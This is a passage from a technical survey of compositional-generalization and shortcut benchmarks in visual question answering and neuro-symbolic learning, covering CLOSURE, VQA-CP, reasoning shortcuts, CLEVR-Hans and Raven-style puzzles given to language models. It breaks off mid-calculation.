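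TbD-net kept nearly all its accuracy on A. The comparison with IEP isn't quite even, because TbD-net's training relies on correct programs and IEP received none during fine-tuning. Mascharka and colleagues write that fine-tuning "rectifies the entanglement" of shape with colour, which is mostly right. TbD-net's shape recognition rose from 22% to 81% on the swapped pairs but fell from 90% to 77% on the original ones.

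### Doing better without seeing condition B

PTGRN, the network in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2018), scored 97.35% on A and 83.50% on B with no fine-tuning. It lost about 14 points, while IEP and FiLM each lost about 23, with FiLM falling from 98.3% to 75.6%. PTGRN uses a general-purpose grammar parser to arrange the words of the question in a tree, then works up the tree, looking for each word's part of the picture and passing on what it finds. It handles "purple" and "block" in separate steps, which may be why it could find purple blocks after training only on blocks of other colours.

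Akyürek and Andreas (2022), in *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, changed the training data instead of the network. They argue that if a question's meaning depends only on the types of its words and how they match the picture, then swapping two words of the same type everywhere, along with what they refer to, must give another valid example. Suppose a picture contains one yellow cube and two green ones, and the question asks how many yellow things there are. If yellow and green are swapped in both the picture and the question, the answer is still one. Replacing yellow with green without the reverse swap would make all three cubes green, and the old answer would be wrong.

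Their program finds the swaps automatically. It turns each picture into a 16-by-16 grid of codes, drawn from a set of 32, and uses a statistical method from machine translation to match the codes to words. It treats two words as the same type if they occur in the same contexts. With these swaps added to its training, an ordinary transformer's score rose from 73.3% to 85.9% on condition B and fell slightly, from 93.6% to 92.0%, on standard CLEVR.

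Akyürek and Andreas report a gain of more than seven points over the best earlier system, but their comparison leaves out PTGRN, which was only 2.4 points behind. Their method never uses pictures from condition B, but it produces training examples that resemble them, because swapping yellow and red turns a yellow cube into a red one. The researchers in effect supply the assumption that colours are interchangeable, which a network wouldn't necessarily learn from condition A alone.

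### Seven questions that CLEVR never asks

CLOSURE is about the phrases that pick out objects, which can be spatial ("the cube left of the sphere") or matching ("the cube that is the same size as the sphere"). CLEVR uses both kinds, but its templates allow matching phrases in fewer places. A matching phrase can't contain a spatial one, appear in a question that compares two objects, or be joined to another phrase by "and" or "or".

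Bahdanau and colleagues created seven new tests by replacing spatial phrases in CLEVR templates with matching phrases. The examples below follow their templates and refer to the scene from the first section, which contains, from left to right, a small red rubber cube, a large blue metal cylinder, a small green rubber sphere, a large brown metal sphere, and a small purple rubber cylinder. In the test names, "mat" stands for a matching phrase and "spa" for a spatial one.

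| Test | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| embed_spa_mat | Is there a cylinder that is the same size as the sphere left of the brown sphere? | yes |
| embed_mat_spa | Is there a sphere left of the cylinder that is the same material as the brown sphere? | no |
| compare_mat | There is another thing that is the same material as the blue cylinder; does it have the same shape as the green sphere? | yes |
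| compare_mat_spa | There is another thing that is the same material as the blue cylinder; does it have the same size as the cylinder right of the green sphere? | no |
| and_mat_spa | What is the colour of the thing that is left of the green sphere and is the same size as the brown sphere? | blue |
| or_mat | How many things are cubes or small things that are the same shape as the brown sphere? | 2 |
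| or_mat_spa | How many things are objects right of the green sphere or small things that are the same shape as the brown sphere? | 3 |

CLEVR has many questions with "left of the green sphere", many with "the same size as the brown sphere", and many that join two spatial phrases with "and". But no CLEVR template joins a spatial phrase to a matching one, so the and_mat_spa question has zero probability in CLEVR. A network can't have seen a few examples by luck, as it might if the question were only rare.

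For each test, the researchers also measured accuracy on the most similar questions that CLEVR does ask. On the first four tests, every model scored at least 97% on these. The scores below are percentages on the new questions, averaged over five or ten training runs. Tensor-NMN is Bahdanau and colleagues' name for the module network design used in IEP, and Vector-NMN is their own design.

| Test | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | Tensor-NMN | Tensor-NMN, given the correct program | Vector-NMN, given the correct program |
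|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| embed_spa_mat | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| embed_mat_spa | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| compare_mat | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| compare_mat_spa | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 89.8 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| and_mat_spa | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 37.6 | 64.9 | 86.3 |
| or_mat | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 34.1 | 44.8 | 91.5 |
| or_mat_spa | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 25.5 | 47.9 | 88.6 |

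The answers to the two "or" tests are always one, two or three, in equal numbers, so guessing among these three would get a third right. FiLM did no better than that, although it had scored 91% on the questions most similar to or_mat, but only 75% on those most similar to or_mat_spa. On the two comparison tests, where guessing gives 50%, FiLM and MAC both scored about 66%.

Without extra examples, NS-VQA scored above 95% on the first four tests and failed badly only where a matching phrase had to combine with "and" or "or". Bahdanau and colleagues therefore understate how well it did when they write that all models "fare similarly badly". In these experiments, NS-VQA only had to learn to translate questions into programs, so all its errors were translation errors. Its results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points on or_mat. All the runs did perfectly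 on CLEVR, but evidently only some learned a way of translating that also worked on the new questions.

### Why the correct program wasn't enough

A module network should be well suited to this test because it is built from parts designed to fit together in any order. Wrong programs explain some of Tensor-NMN's errors, but it scored only 44.8% on or_mat even when the researchers gave it the correct program, so its modules must also have failed to work together.

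In Tensor-NMN, each module passes the next one a stack of 128 feature maps, each 14 by 14, or about 25,000 numbers. Only the first module receives the picture, so these maps must carry everything the later modules need. Because the maps are so large and the modules train together, a module can end up encoding its results in a form that only its usual successors have learned to use. In CLEVR, for example, "same size" never occurs in a program that also checks whether two colours are equal. CLOSURE puts both in one program, so the later modules may receive maps unlike any from training.

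Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the size of these maps was the problem and designed Vector-NMN to test the idea. Each module passes on only the highest value in each feature map, wherever in the picture it occurs. To make up for the lost detail, every module also receives the picture. The modules share the same image filters, and each operation adjusts them with its own multipliers and offsets, as in FiLM.

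Given the correct program, Vector-NMN did about as well on six of the seven tests as on similar CLEVR questions. On the seventh, and_mat_spa, it scored 86.3%, compared with 98.1% on the similar CLEVR questions. To find out which change had helped, the researchers tried a Tensor-NMN whose modules all received the picture, and another whose modules shared filters but still passed on full feature maps. Neither closed the gap with Vector-NMN, so the narrow connection between modules seems to matter most.

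Vector-NMN still needs to be given the program. When a learned translator supplied the programs, its score on and_mat_spa fell to 32.5%. Tensor-NMN did better in an earlier study by Bahdanau and other colleagues, which used simpler questions of the form "Is there an X left of Y?". It generalized perfectly to new pairs of objects when its modules formed a tree. They don't explain why the two results differ.

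### What 36 examples changed

The researchers then added 36 examples of each test to the training data, 252 in all, each repeated 300 times among the ordinary CLEVR questions. When the examples came with correct programs, NS-VQA reached 100% on every test. Without programs, it had to search for ones that gave the right answers. It scored at least 99.5% on six tests but only 51.2% on and_mat_spa, because the translator gave the correct kind of program such a low probability that the search never tried it. Vector-NMN failed on the same test for the same reason, scoring 40.8%.

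MAC uses no programs, so it required no program search. Its score on and_mat_spa rose from 63.7% to 93.0%, but it reached only 80.7% and 83.3% on the comparison tests, well below the roughly 99% it scores on similar CLEVR questions.

So few examples couldn't have taught NS-VQA what "same size" or "or" means, so it must have learned these from CLEVR and lacked only examples that combine them. Its original failure therefore looks more like the narrow rules that networks learned from the held-out matrix puzzles than like RAVEN's answer-panel shortcut. On CoGenT, by contrast, TbD-net's errors on shape show directly that it was using colour.

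### Splits that reverse the usual answers

Researchers can't control the colours and shapes in a collection of photographs, but they can choose which questions go into training and which into the test. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, did this with VQA, whose answers are often easy to guess from the first few words of the question. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, then divided the groups between training and test to create VQA-CP (Changing Priors). The most common answer to "What sport" questions is tennis in the training data and skiing in the test. A model that has learned to answer "tennis" without using the image will do badly, and every model they tested did much worse than on the original split.

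Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, later measured the drop for the second version of the dataset. A standard model scored 64.7% on questions held back from the training data and 38.8% on the test set. On yes-or-no questions alone, it fell from 79.5% to 43.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

They also found a shortcut in the test. Its answer frequencies are roughly the reverse of those in training, so anyone who knows how the split was made can favor answers that were rare in training. They wrote a program that does this by ignoring the picture and picking an answer at random, with a probability inversely proportional to how often that answer followed the question's opening words in training. If "yes" were correct for 90% of the training questions with a given opening and 10% of the test questions with that opening, the program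 would answer "no" 90% of the time and be right 82% of the time.

On the real test, the program got 83.3% of the yes-or-no questions and 49.3% of the number questions right. The best published methods the paper lists had scored 72.8% and 31.1%. On all other questions the program scored almost zero, because there are too many possible answers to guess from. A second trick was to forbid the standard model's highest-rated answer. That raised the model's score on yes-or-no questions from 43% to 82% in the test, but lowered it from 79% to 44% on questions like those in training.

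Nobody would seriously propose either method to answer questions, but Teney and colleagues argue that most methods designed for VQA-CP relied on the same knowledge, some unintentionally. VQA-CP has no validation set, so many researchers chose their settings using the test set, and the settings that scored best could be those that happened to reverse the usual answers. Researchers also tended to check performance on ordinary questions by retraining the model on the original dataset, where the answers are more balanced. This hid the damage, because a method that avoids the most common training answers loses much less accuracy when "yes" and "no" are about equally common.

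They recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data, with 8,000 training questions held back for the purpose, and concentrating on questions that are hard to guess. CoGenT's usual procedure already tests the same model on both conditions. A network could get condition B right by treating all the colours as swapped, but it would then fail on condition A.

### Splits for models trained on the web

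These splits depend on knowing everything the network has trained on. Nobody outside the developers can know this for current vision-language models, whose training data Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) describe as "web-scale and opaque" in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*. Researchers now look for leaked test questions after the fact, for example by searching for overlapping text. Even a perfect search wouldn't make CoGenT reliable for these models, because a model could have seen a red cube elsewhere without seeing any CLEVR pictures.

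A high score on condition B is therefore weak evidence that a web-trained model can recombine colours and shapes, because the combinations may not be new to it. A low score would be more informative than it was for the networks of 2017, because their training data never showed a red cube, while a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen one. CLOSURE remains more useful, since researchers can still compare a model's accuracy on its questions with its accuracy on similar ones from CLEVR. A large gap would show that accuracy depends on how the phrases combine, whatever the model has trained on, but a small gap wouldn't show that the combinations were new.

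Web data also contains confounders. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) asked leading models which objects several real-world scenes share. The models invented objects more often when the scenes contained similar things. They may have been relying on which objects tend to appear together in their training data, much as a model might infer a cube from the colour blue, but this is a guess without access to that data.

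Much recent work on recombination in simple scenes controls at least one stage of training. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reserves 20% of object combinations for a test with questions about pictures and trains models on smaller and smaller shares of the rest. Its object-centric models learn from the output of pretrained vision networks, which may already have seen the reserved combinations. *Quantum Models with Multi-Stage Training for Compositional Concept Generalization* (2026) uses pictures of just two shapes, each with a correct caption such as "cone right cube" and a wrong one that swaps left and right, and leaves some combinations out of training. The paper cites earlier findings that even tests this small are hard for modern vision-language models, especially on combinations absent from training.

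Another way round the problem is to invent concepts that can't be on the web. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) gives made-up names to visual concepts and fine-tunes pretrained models that can draw and describe pictures. Training covers 80% of the possible combinations of names. The remaining combinations are a meaningful test because the link between name and concept is new, even if the shapes and colours are not. The models drew these combinations with high accuracy, so they had learned the separate concepts and not just a picture for each set of names. But they described the same concepts badly, sometimes no better than chance. A model can therefore recombine concepts in one kind of output and fail to in another, so a CLEVR-style test, which accepts only answers in words, could miss the ability.

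The most thorough solution is to build the training data from scratch. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) generates about a million scenes with CLEVR's software, adding new colours and shapes, and sets some aside for evaluation. Researchers with that much control could run a real CoGenT on a modern design by keeping chosen pairs of colour and shape out of the scenes, provided the pairs appeared nowhere else in the training data. Results from a model trained on simple solids might not carry over to one trained on the web.

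## Right answers from wrong internal concepts

NS-VQA's score fell when it recorded cubes as cylinders on CoGenT, which made the mistake easy to notice. But a neuro-symbolic model can also apply a correct rule to explicit concepts that stand for the wrong things and still get every answer right, so its score doesn't reveal the mistake.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a very small example. A model sees two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and has to say whether exactly one of them is a 1 (exclusive-or). A network reads the digits, and a fixed rule turns the two readings into an answer. Training corrects only the answer. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

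| Digits shown | Digits read | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no | no |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no | no |

The model answers every problem correctly while misreading every digit. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Unlike in the shortcuts from earlier sections, the model uses the whole input and applies the intended rule, so neither hiding part of the input nor testing on new exclusive-or problems would expose the error. It appears only when someone reuses the digit reader with another rule, such as "both digits are 1", or takes its readings as an explanation of the answer.

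### Which matrix rules fix the values

The same thing can happen in a matrix puzzle. Suppose a solver's network gives each shade of grey a number from 1 to *m*, but the numbers are scrambled, so that shade *v* gets the number π(*v*). No two shades get the same number. Whether the solver still picks the right panel depends on the puzzle's rule.

Under the Constant rule, a row (*a*, *a*, *a*) becomes (π(*a*), π(*a*), π(*a*)), which is still constant. The solver looks for a panel that it reads as π(*a*), and only shade *a* fits. Distribute Three also still holds, because three values that recur in every row still recur after relabelling. In the I-RAVEN puzzle used earlier, the types were 3, 6, 4 in the top row, 4, 3, 6 in the middle row and 6, 4 in the bottom row. If the solver swaps 3 and 6, it reads these rows as 6, 3, 4, then 4, 6, 3, then 3, 4. It therefore picks the panel it reads as 6,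 which is type 3, the correct answer.

Every one-to-one relabelling therefore passes both rules. With ten shades, there are 10! = 3,628,800 of them, and only one is right.

Progression is much stricter. Take a row that rises by one, (*a*, *a* + 1, *a* + 2). For the solver to see a steady step, it needs

π(*a* + 1) − π(*a*) = π(*a* + 2) − π(*a* + 1).

If training covers every such row, the numbers π assigns to neighbouring shades must all differ by the same amount *d*, so π(*v*) = π(1) + *d*(*v* − 1). Because π uses each number from 1 to *m* once, *d* can only be 1 or −1. So the only possible numberings are the correct one and its reverse, in which darkening looks like lightening.

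Arithmetic also rules out the reverse, because it requires π(*a* + *b*) = π(*a*) + π(*b*) whenever the sum is in range. Setting *b* = 1 repeatedly gives π(*v*) = *v*·π(1), and the only solution that uses each number once is π(*v*) = *v*.

A model trained on sums learns to read the digits correctly only if training includes enough different sums. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a digit reader trained on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If it reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, it still gets both totals right.

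Training on Constant and Distribute Three alone cannot determine what the values mean. This may be another reason solvers fail on A-I-RAVEN, where a held-out attribute usually follows only Constant in training. A solver that learns its shades from the answers could have a perfect Progression rule and still fail on a colour progression, because it numbers the shades in a random order. Labelling the shades in training would help, but labelling each puzzle's rule would not, since a constant row stays constant when the numbers are scrambled.

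*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes reasoning shortcuts in general to symmetries in the constraints, meaning changes to the concepts that leave every constraint satisfied.

### Counting the mappings

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turn this into a formula. Write *g* for the true concepts in a picture, such as the pair of digits (0, 1), and α(*g*) for what the network reads. Write β for the rule that turns concepts into an answer. A mapping α leaves all training answers correct if

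β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

The number of such mappings is

*N* = Σ **1**[β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data],

where the sum runs over every mapping the network could learn, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The correct mapping always qualifies, so *N* is at least 1, and the other *N* − 1 are reasoning shortcuts. The formula assumes that a picture determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer.

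For exclusive-or with two digits, a network that reads each digit separately has four possible mappings: the correct one, the swap, "always 0" and "always 1". The last two give wrong answers, so *N* = 2. A network that reads both digits together can read each of the four pairs as either of the two pairs with the same answer, so *N* = 2⁴ = 16.

Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a program, countrss, that does this counting before anyone trains a model. With three digits and a complete training set, it finds 6 mappings for the rule "all three are 1" and 24 for exclusive-or (an odd number of digits are 1). Each of the 6 puts the digits in a different order. Exclusive-or has four times as many because the network can also swap 0 and 1 in any two of the three digits. With only one training example, exclusive-or has 192 mappings, and the other rule has 48 if the example's answer is yes and 336 if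 it is no.

A complete training set doesn't solve the problem in practice either. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model on every combination of three digits. DeepProbLog reasons with probabilities, while Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks penalise a network for outputs that break the rule. The researchers collected 30 runs of each kind that fitted the answers almost perfectly, and all 90 had learned a reasoning shortcut. None of the models learned one when the researchers forced them to process each digit independently of the others.

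Whether that remedy works depends on the task. If one network reads all three digits, it can't swap 0 and 1 throughout and still answer correctly, because the swap would change whether the number of 1s is odd. With two or four digits, the network could make the swap and still be right.

### What the remedies rule out

Each remedy that Marconato and colleagues analyse adds a condition to the formula. The scrambled shades show how much the conditions differ:

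| Remedy | Added condition | Effect on the ten scrambled shades |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | α(*g*) is correct wherever a label exists | fixes every labelled shade |
| Several tasks | answers are correct under every task's rule | adding Progression leaves two numberings; adding Arithmetic leaves one |
| Reconstruction | α gives different readings to different concepts | none, since no two shades share a number |
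| Independent reading | each reading depends only on its own true concept | none, since the scrambling is within one attribute |

Reconstruction trains the model to redraw the picture from its concepts. This discourages the model from merging two concepts, because the merged concept lacks information needed for the drawing. But reconstruction doesn't help the model identify which of two distinct concepts is which.

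Training on several tasks worked very well in a test with three pairs of handwritten digits. The researchers measured concept quality with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses examples of a class or reports ones that aren't there. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.0 when it learned only to add the digits, 37.6 when it learned only to multiply them, and 99.8 when it learned both. However, a second task that uses the same concepts is difficult to find.

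Other remedies often had to be combined. In another test, the models learned sums from only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, and none of them mixed an even digit with an odd one. With no remedy beyond independent reading, the Semantic Loss model scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. Its digit score was 0.1 with reconstruction, 21.5 with labels for some of the concepts, and 61.5 with both. Logic Tensor Networks gained nothing from the labels alone but scored 98.6 on the digits when the training also encouraged the model to use all ten digits equally often.

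A newer method needs very few labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that one labelled example per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4% to 96% on a similar even-and-odd task, and from 25% to 94% on a task about patterns of coloured shapes. The theory assumes that examples of the same concept cluster in the network's internal representation. If a model has already separated the concepts but given them the wrong names, one labelled example of each may be enough to correct the names.

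A consistent swap makes no difference for exclusive-or alone, where it could be considered an odd choice of names rather than an error. But according to the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues, people who read the model's explanations will assume that a concept called "red light" detects red lights. And renaming concepts can't repair a model that has merged two of them.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes learning a different meaning from satisfying a constraint trivially. An example of the second is a model that never detects pedestrians and so always satisfies the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop".

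### Label scores and concept scores in rsbench

rsbench, a suite by Bortolotti and colleagues, contains arithmetic, logic and driving tasks that permit reasoning shortcuts, and tools for measuring concept quality. In one test, models had to determine whether an odd number of four handwritten digits were 1s. DeepProbLog got 99% of the answers right but only 51% of the digits. A separate network read each digit, so the answers would stay the same if an even number of the networks swapped 0s and 1s. In most of the possible combinations, exactly two networks make the swap, which would give a concept accuracy of 50%.

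The table shows F1 scores on three other tasks, averaged over ten runs. The models received no concept labels.

| Task | DeepProbLog: answers | DeepProbLog: concepts | Logic Tensor Networks: answers | Logic Tensor Networks: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 94 | 6 | 66 | 5 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 87 | 25 | 77 | 35 |
| Rendered traffic scenes | 80 | 49 | 82 | 46 |

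The rules in the driving task require a model to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, so a model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops at the right times. Bortolotti and colleagues then changed the rules to those for an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 80 to 62 and that of Logic Tensor Networks from 82 to 72. A plain neural network's score fell further, from 93 to 47, so the explicit concepts still seem to have helped somewhat.

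Concept labels can make a model's answers worse. On a related task with real dashcam pictures, Marconato and colleagues found that the labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its answer score from 71.4 to 68.2.

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) introduced CLE4EVR, the suite's CLEVR-like task. In the original version, the model classifies two objects as having the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. It trains on five sets of pictures in turn, each with two new colours and two new shapes. If grey and red appear in one set and green and blue in the next, the model can represent green as grey and blue as red and still answer correctly, because it never has to compare colours from different sets.

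DeepProbLog did poorly when objects from different sets appeared together. Without concept labels, its accuracy on new combinations was about 25%, roughly what guessing among four answers would give. A method that used some concept labels and kept the learned concepts stable from one set to the next scored about 60 points higher than the next-best method. Labels for about 12 pictures per set were enough for a large improvement.

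The rsbench version asks whether any two objects in a scene share both colour and shape. Bortolotti and colleagues don't report scores for it, but they write that if training includes every colour and shape, the only remaining shortcuts are those that assign one object's properties to another. They overlook relabelling. A model that swaps red and blue everywhere will still judge correctly whether two objects match, just as it would with a Constant row.

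### CLEVR-Hans: right concepts, wrong rule

A model can also read the objects correctly and learn the wrong rule about them. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built CLEVR-Hans to test for this. The model sorts CLEVR scenes into classes, each defined by a rule. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three:

| Class | Intended rule | Confounder in training and validation |
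|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always grey |
| 2 | a small sphere and a small metal cube | the small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | none |

In the test pictures, the large cube can be any colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them with confounders.

Stammer and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a neuro-symbolic model. The neuro-symbolic model's vision stage, trained beforehand with labels for CLEVR's objects, lists the objects in a scene and their attributes. A second network learns to classify the scene from this list without being given the class rules, so it can learn "grey cube" as easily as "cube".

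| Model | CLEVR-Hans3: validation | CLEVR-Hans3: test | CLEVR-Hans7: validation | CLEVR-Hans7: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Convolutional, explanations corrected | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Neuro-symbolic | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Neuro-symbolic, explanations corrected | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

Both models were less accurate without the confounders. On CLEVR-Hans3, the grey cube caused most of the convolutional network's difficulty, and the metal sphere caused little.

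### Correcting the explanation

The researchers then tried to repair the models by correcting their explanations. For the convolutional network, an explanation is a heat map of the parts of the picture that influenced its answer. The correction penalised the network when this map didn't match the outlines of the relevant objects. It barely helped on CLEVR-Hans3, because a cube's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so the map can highlight the right object even when the network is relying on the object's grey colour.

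The neuro-symbolic model's explanation is a table of objects and attributes, with a number for how much each entry influenced the answer. A correction can therefore mark "large" and "cube" as relevant and "grey" as irrelevant, but someone has to know the right rule to write it. Stammer and colleagues simulated a user who supplied the true class rules in this form, and they penalized the model during training when its explanations differed from them. Test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 rose from 81.7% to 91.3%. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the model also received the true list of objects, so most of the remaining errors probably came from the vision stage.

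Stammer and colleagues also tried a single instruction that requires less knowledge, never to use the colour grey. This raised test accuracy on class 1 from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the three classes count equally towards overall accuracy, accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83% on average. They describe the overall effect as a minor advantage and don't discuss this loss.

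Later researchers often judge a model by the gap between its validation and test scores, which *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) uses as its measure of robustness to shortcuts. A model with a small gap can still make many errors. The method in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025), which compares new scenes with stored cases, lost only a little accuracy between validation and test on CLEVR-Hans3, but its test score was 75.1%. According to *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025), a symbolic solver called NEUMANN combines high accuracy with resistance to the confounders. It benefits from vision trained on CLEVR and from carefully designed background knowledge.

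### Programs written from twenty pictures

Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, replaced the specialised vision stage with a general vision-language model. The model proposes objects, properties and actions that might matter, then describes each picture in those terms. An ordinary search program then looks for a logical rule that separates positive from negative examples and applies it to new pictures.

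They turned the three CLEVR-Hans3 classes into three yes-or-no tasks with 20 labelled pictures each. Guessing gives 50%, so the scores aren't comparable with those of Stammer and colleagues. Five open models scored between 46.1% and 50.0% when asked directly, and between 66.1% and 86.1% with the search program. Since the same models supplied the descriptions, the large gains mean that finding the rule must have been a major part of their difficulty.

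The evidence for GPT-5 is weaker. It scored 65.0% on its own with high reasoning effort, 68.3% with the search program and no extended reasoning, and 70.0% with the program and low reasoning effort. Each score comes from a single run. All three are multiples of one sixtieth, and if the test had 60 pictures, GPT-5 got only two or three more right with the program than without it.

Because the learned rule is a readable program, people can check it for shortcuts. Some of the programs written with Qwen3-VL, one of the open models, relied on the colours red and gold. With only 20 pictures, an irrelevant colour can easily match the right answer by chance. The confounders deliberately built into CLEVR-Hans3 are different. When Wüst and colleagues removed both words from the list of allowed properties, accuracy rose by 13.3 points. Another model, InternVL3, often left out the sizes of objects. Adding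 a function that queried size directly raised its accuracy to as much as 96%, although this also gave the system a hint that size was worth checking.

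## What vision-language models do with matrix and Bongard puzzles

CoPINet was trained on 42,000 RAVEN puzzles before it was tested. A general vision-language model usually gets a puzzle with a sentence or two of instructions and no practice, so its score can't be interpreted in the same way.

When a model has been trained on much of the web, researchers can't keep colour progressions out of its training data. Such a model has also had less reason to learn RAVEN's shortcut, because it wasn't rewarded for comparing the answer panels on thousands of training puzzles, though it might still work out the trick on its own. But it may have seen the test puzzles before, since I-RAVEN's test problems and solutions are openly available online, as Camposampiero and colleagues point out. It may also misread the drawing, and scores alone don't distinguish that from failing to find the rule.

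### Writing a puzzle out as text

Researchers can remove the need for vision by replacing the drawings with words or numbers. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes how the psychologist Taylor Webb and colleagues did this with Raven-style problems. They turned each drawing into a list of attributes such as type, size and colour, much like the number triples used earlier for I-RAVEN. Language models could then consistently choose the right completion.

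Someone looking at a RAVEN drawing has to find the objects, judge whether two greys are the same, and realise that the way a shape is turned doesn't matter. The text version lists only the attributes that follow rules, so a model reading it doesn't have to work out which ones to consider. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier study, arguing that if putting RAVEN into words helps a model so much, the wording must solve part of the problem. A model that succeeds with the text and fails with the picture may therefore perceive the picture poorly, or it may be bad at telling which features matter.

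Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models on 140 RAVEN pictures and 200 matrices made of character strings, which might, for example, grow by two characters at each step. The models did better on the strings. Nine people got 43% of the string puzzles right when choosing from eight options, whereas people score above 80% on RAVEN's pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the models did worse on pictures because of their own limitations, not because the picture task is harder. They may be right, but the strings follow different rules from the pictures, so the comparison changes the puzzles as well as the format. They also found that hints about which patterns to look for made no significant difference in either format, and infer that the models have trouble with the abstract reasoning itself. With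 the pictures, the hints may also have failed because the models misread the drawings.

The program that made the string puzzles produced every wrong answer by altering the correct one, as RAVEN's did, so the correct string may well resemble the other options more than they resemble each other. When the models had to write the missing string instead of choosing it, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56.0% to 38.5% and Grok 4 Fast from 69.0% to 55.5%, while GPT-5 rose from 54.0% to 60.5%. The two drops could be explained by options that hinted at the correct answer. But both of those models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and composing a string that obeys several rules without any working may just be harder than recognising one. A context-blind test would distinguish between these explanations.

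Urgun and Arı (2025), in *An Analysis of Architectural Impact on LLM-based Abstract Visual Reasoning*, left out the answer options. Four small or older models received 1,200 RAVEN-FAIR puzzles as structured text and had to specify the missing panel, which a program then drew and compared with the right one. GPT-4.1-Mini got 46.9% right and the other three between 30.8% and 34.9%, each in the best of five runs. These scores are better than a comparison with the usual 12.5% chance level suggests, because a panel made up at random would almost never be right. The quality of the models' explanations was a poor guide to their accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B's explanations averaged 8.3 out of 10 and GPT-4.1-Mini's 3.1, but GPT-4.1-Mini solved far more puzzles.

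### I-RAVEN-X: longer rows and larger numbers

Camposampiero and colleagues released I-RAVEN-X in October 2025. They designed it to be harder than I-RAVEN and less exposed to leaks. It is text only, with one object per panel. Each row has ten panels instead of three, so an Arithmetic rule involves more numbers. Attributes can take up to 1,000 values instead of ten.

They tested two ordinary language models and two reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering. Task accuracy is the share of puzzles where the model chose the right panel. Arithmetic accuracy is the share of attributes governed by the Arithmetic rule that it predicted correctly.

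| Model | Task: I-RAVEN | Task: I-RAVEN-X | Arithmetic: I-RAVEN | Arithmetic: I-RAVEN-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0% | 74.2% | 45.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 76.6% | 73.6% | 8.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 92.6% | 80.6% | 86.1% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 82.8% | 74.8% | 65.8% |

On average, arithmetic accuracy fell from 59.3% to 4.4% for the ordinary models and from 80.5% to 63.0% for the reasoning models. The ordinary models wrote only about 21 tokens (word fragments) per puzzle, little more than the predicted values, while the reasoning models wrote thousands. So Llama and GPT-4 couldn't do long sums without writing out the steps, but they may still have recognised that the row was a sum.

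It is odd that GPT-4 still chose the right panel three times in four when it got almost none of the arithmetic right. The answer panels probably explain this. Suppose a solver handles every rule except Arithmetic, about which it knows nothing. Suppose also that two of the three attributes can follow Arithmetic, that each does so in a quarter of the puzzles, and that the answers form a cube as in I-RAVEN. Then 9/16 of the puzzles have no arithmetic, 6/16 have one arithmetic attribute, which leaves two candidates, and 1/16 have two, which leaves four. The solver's expected score is

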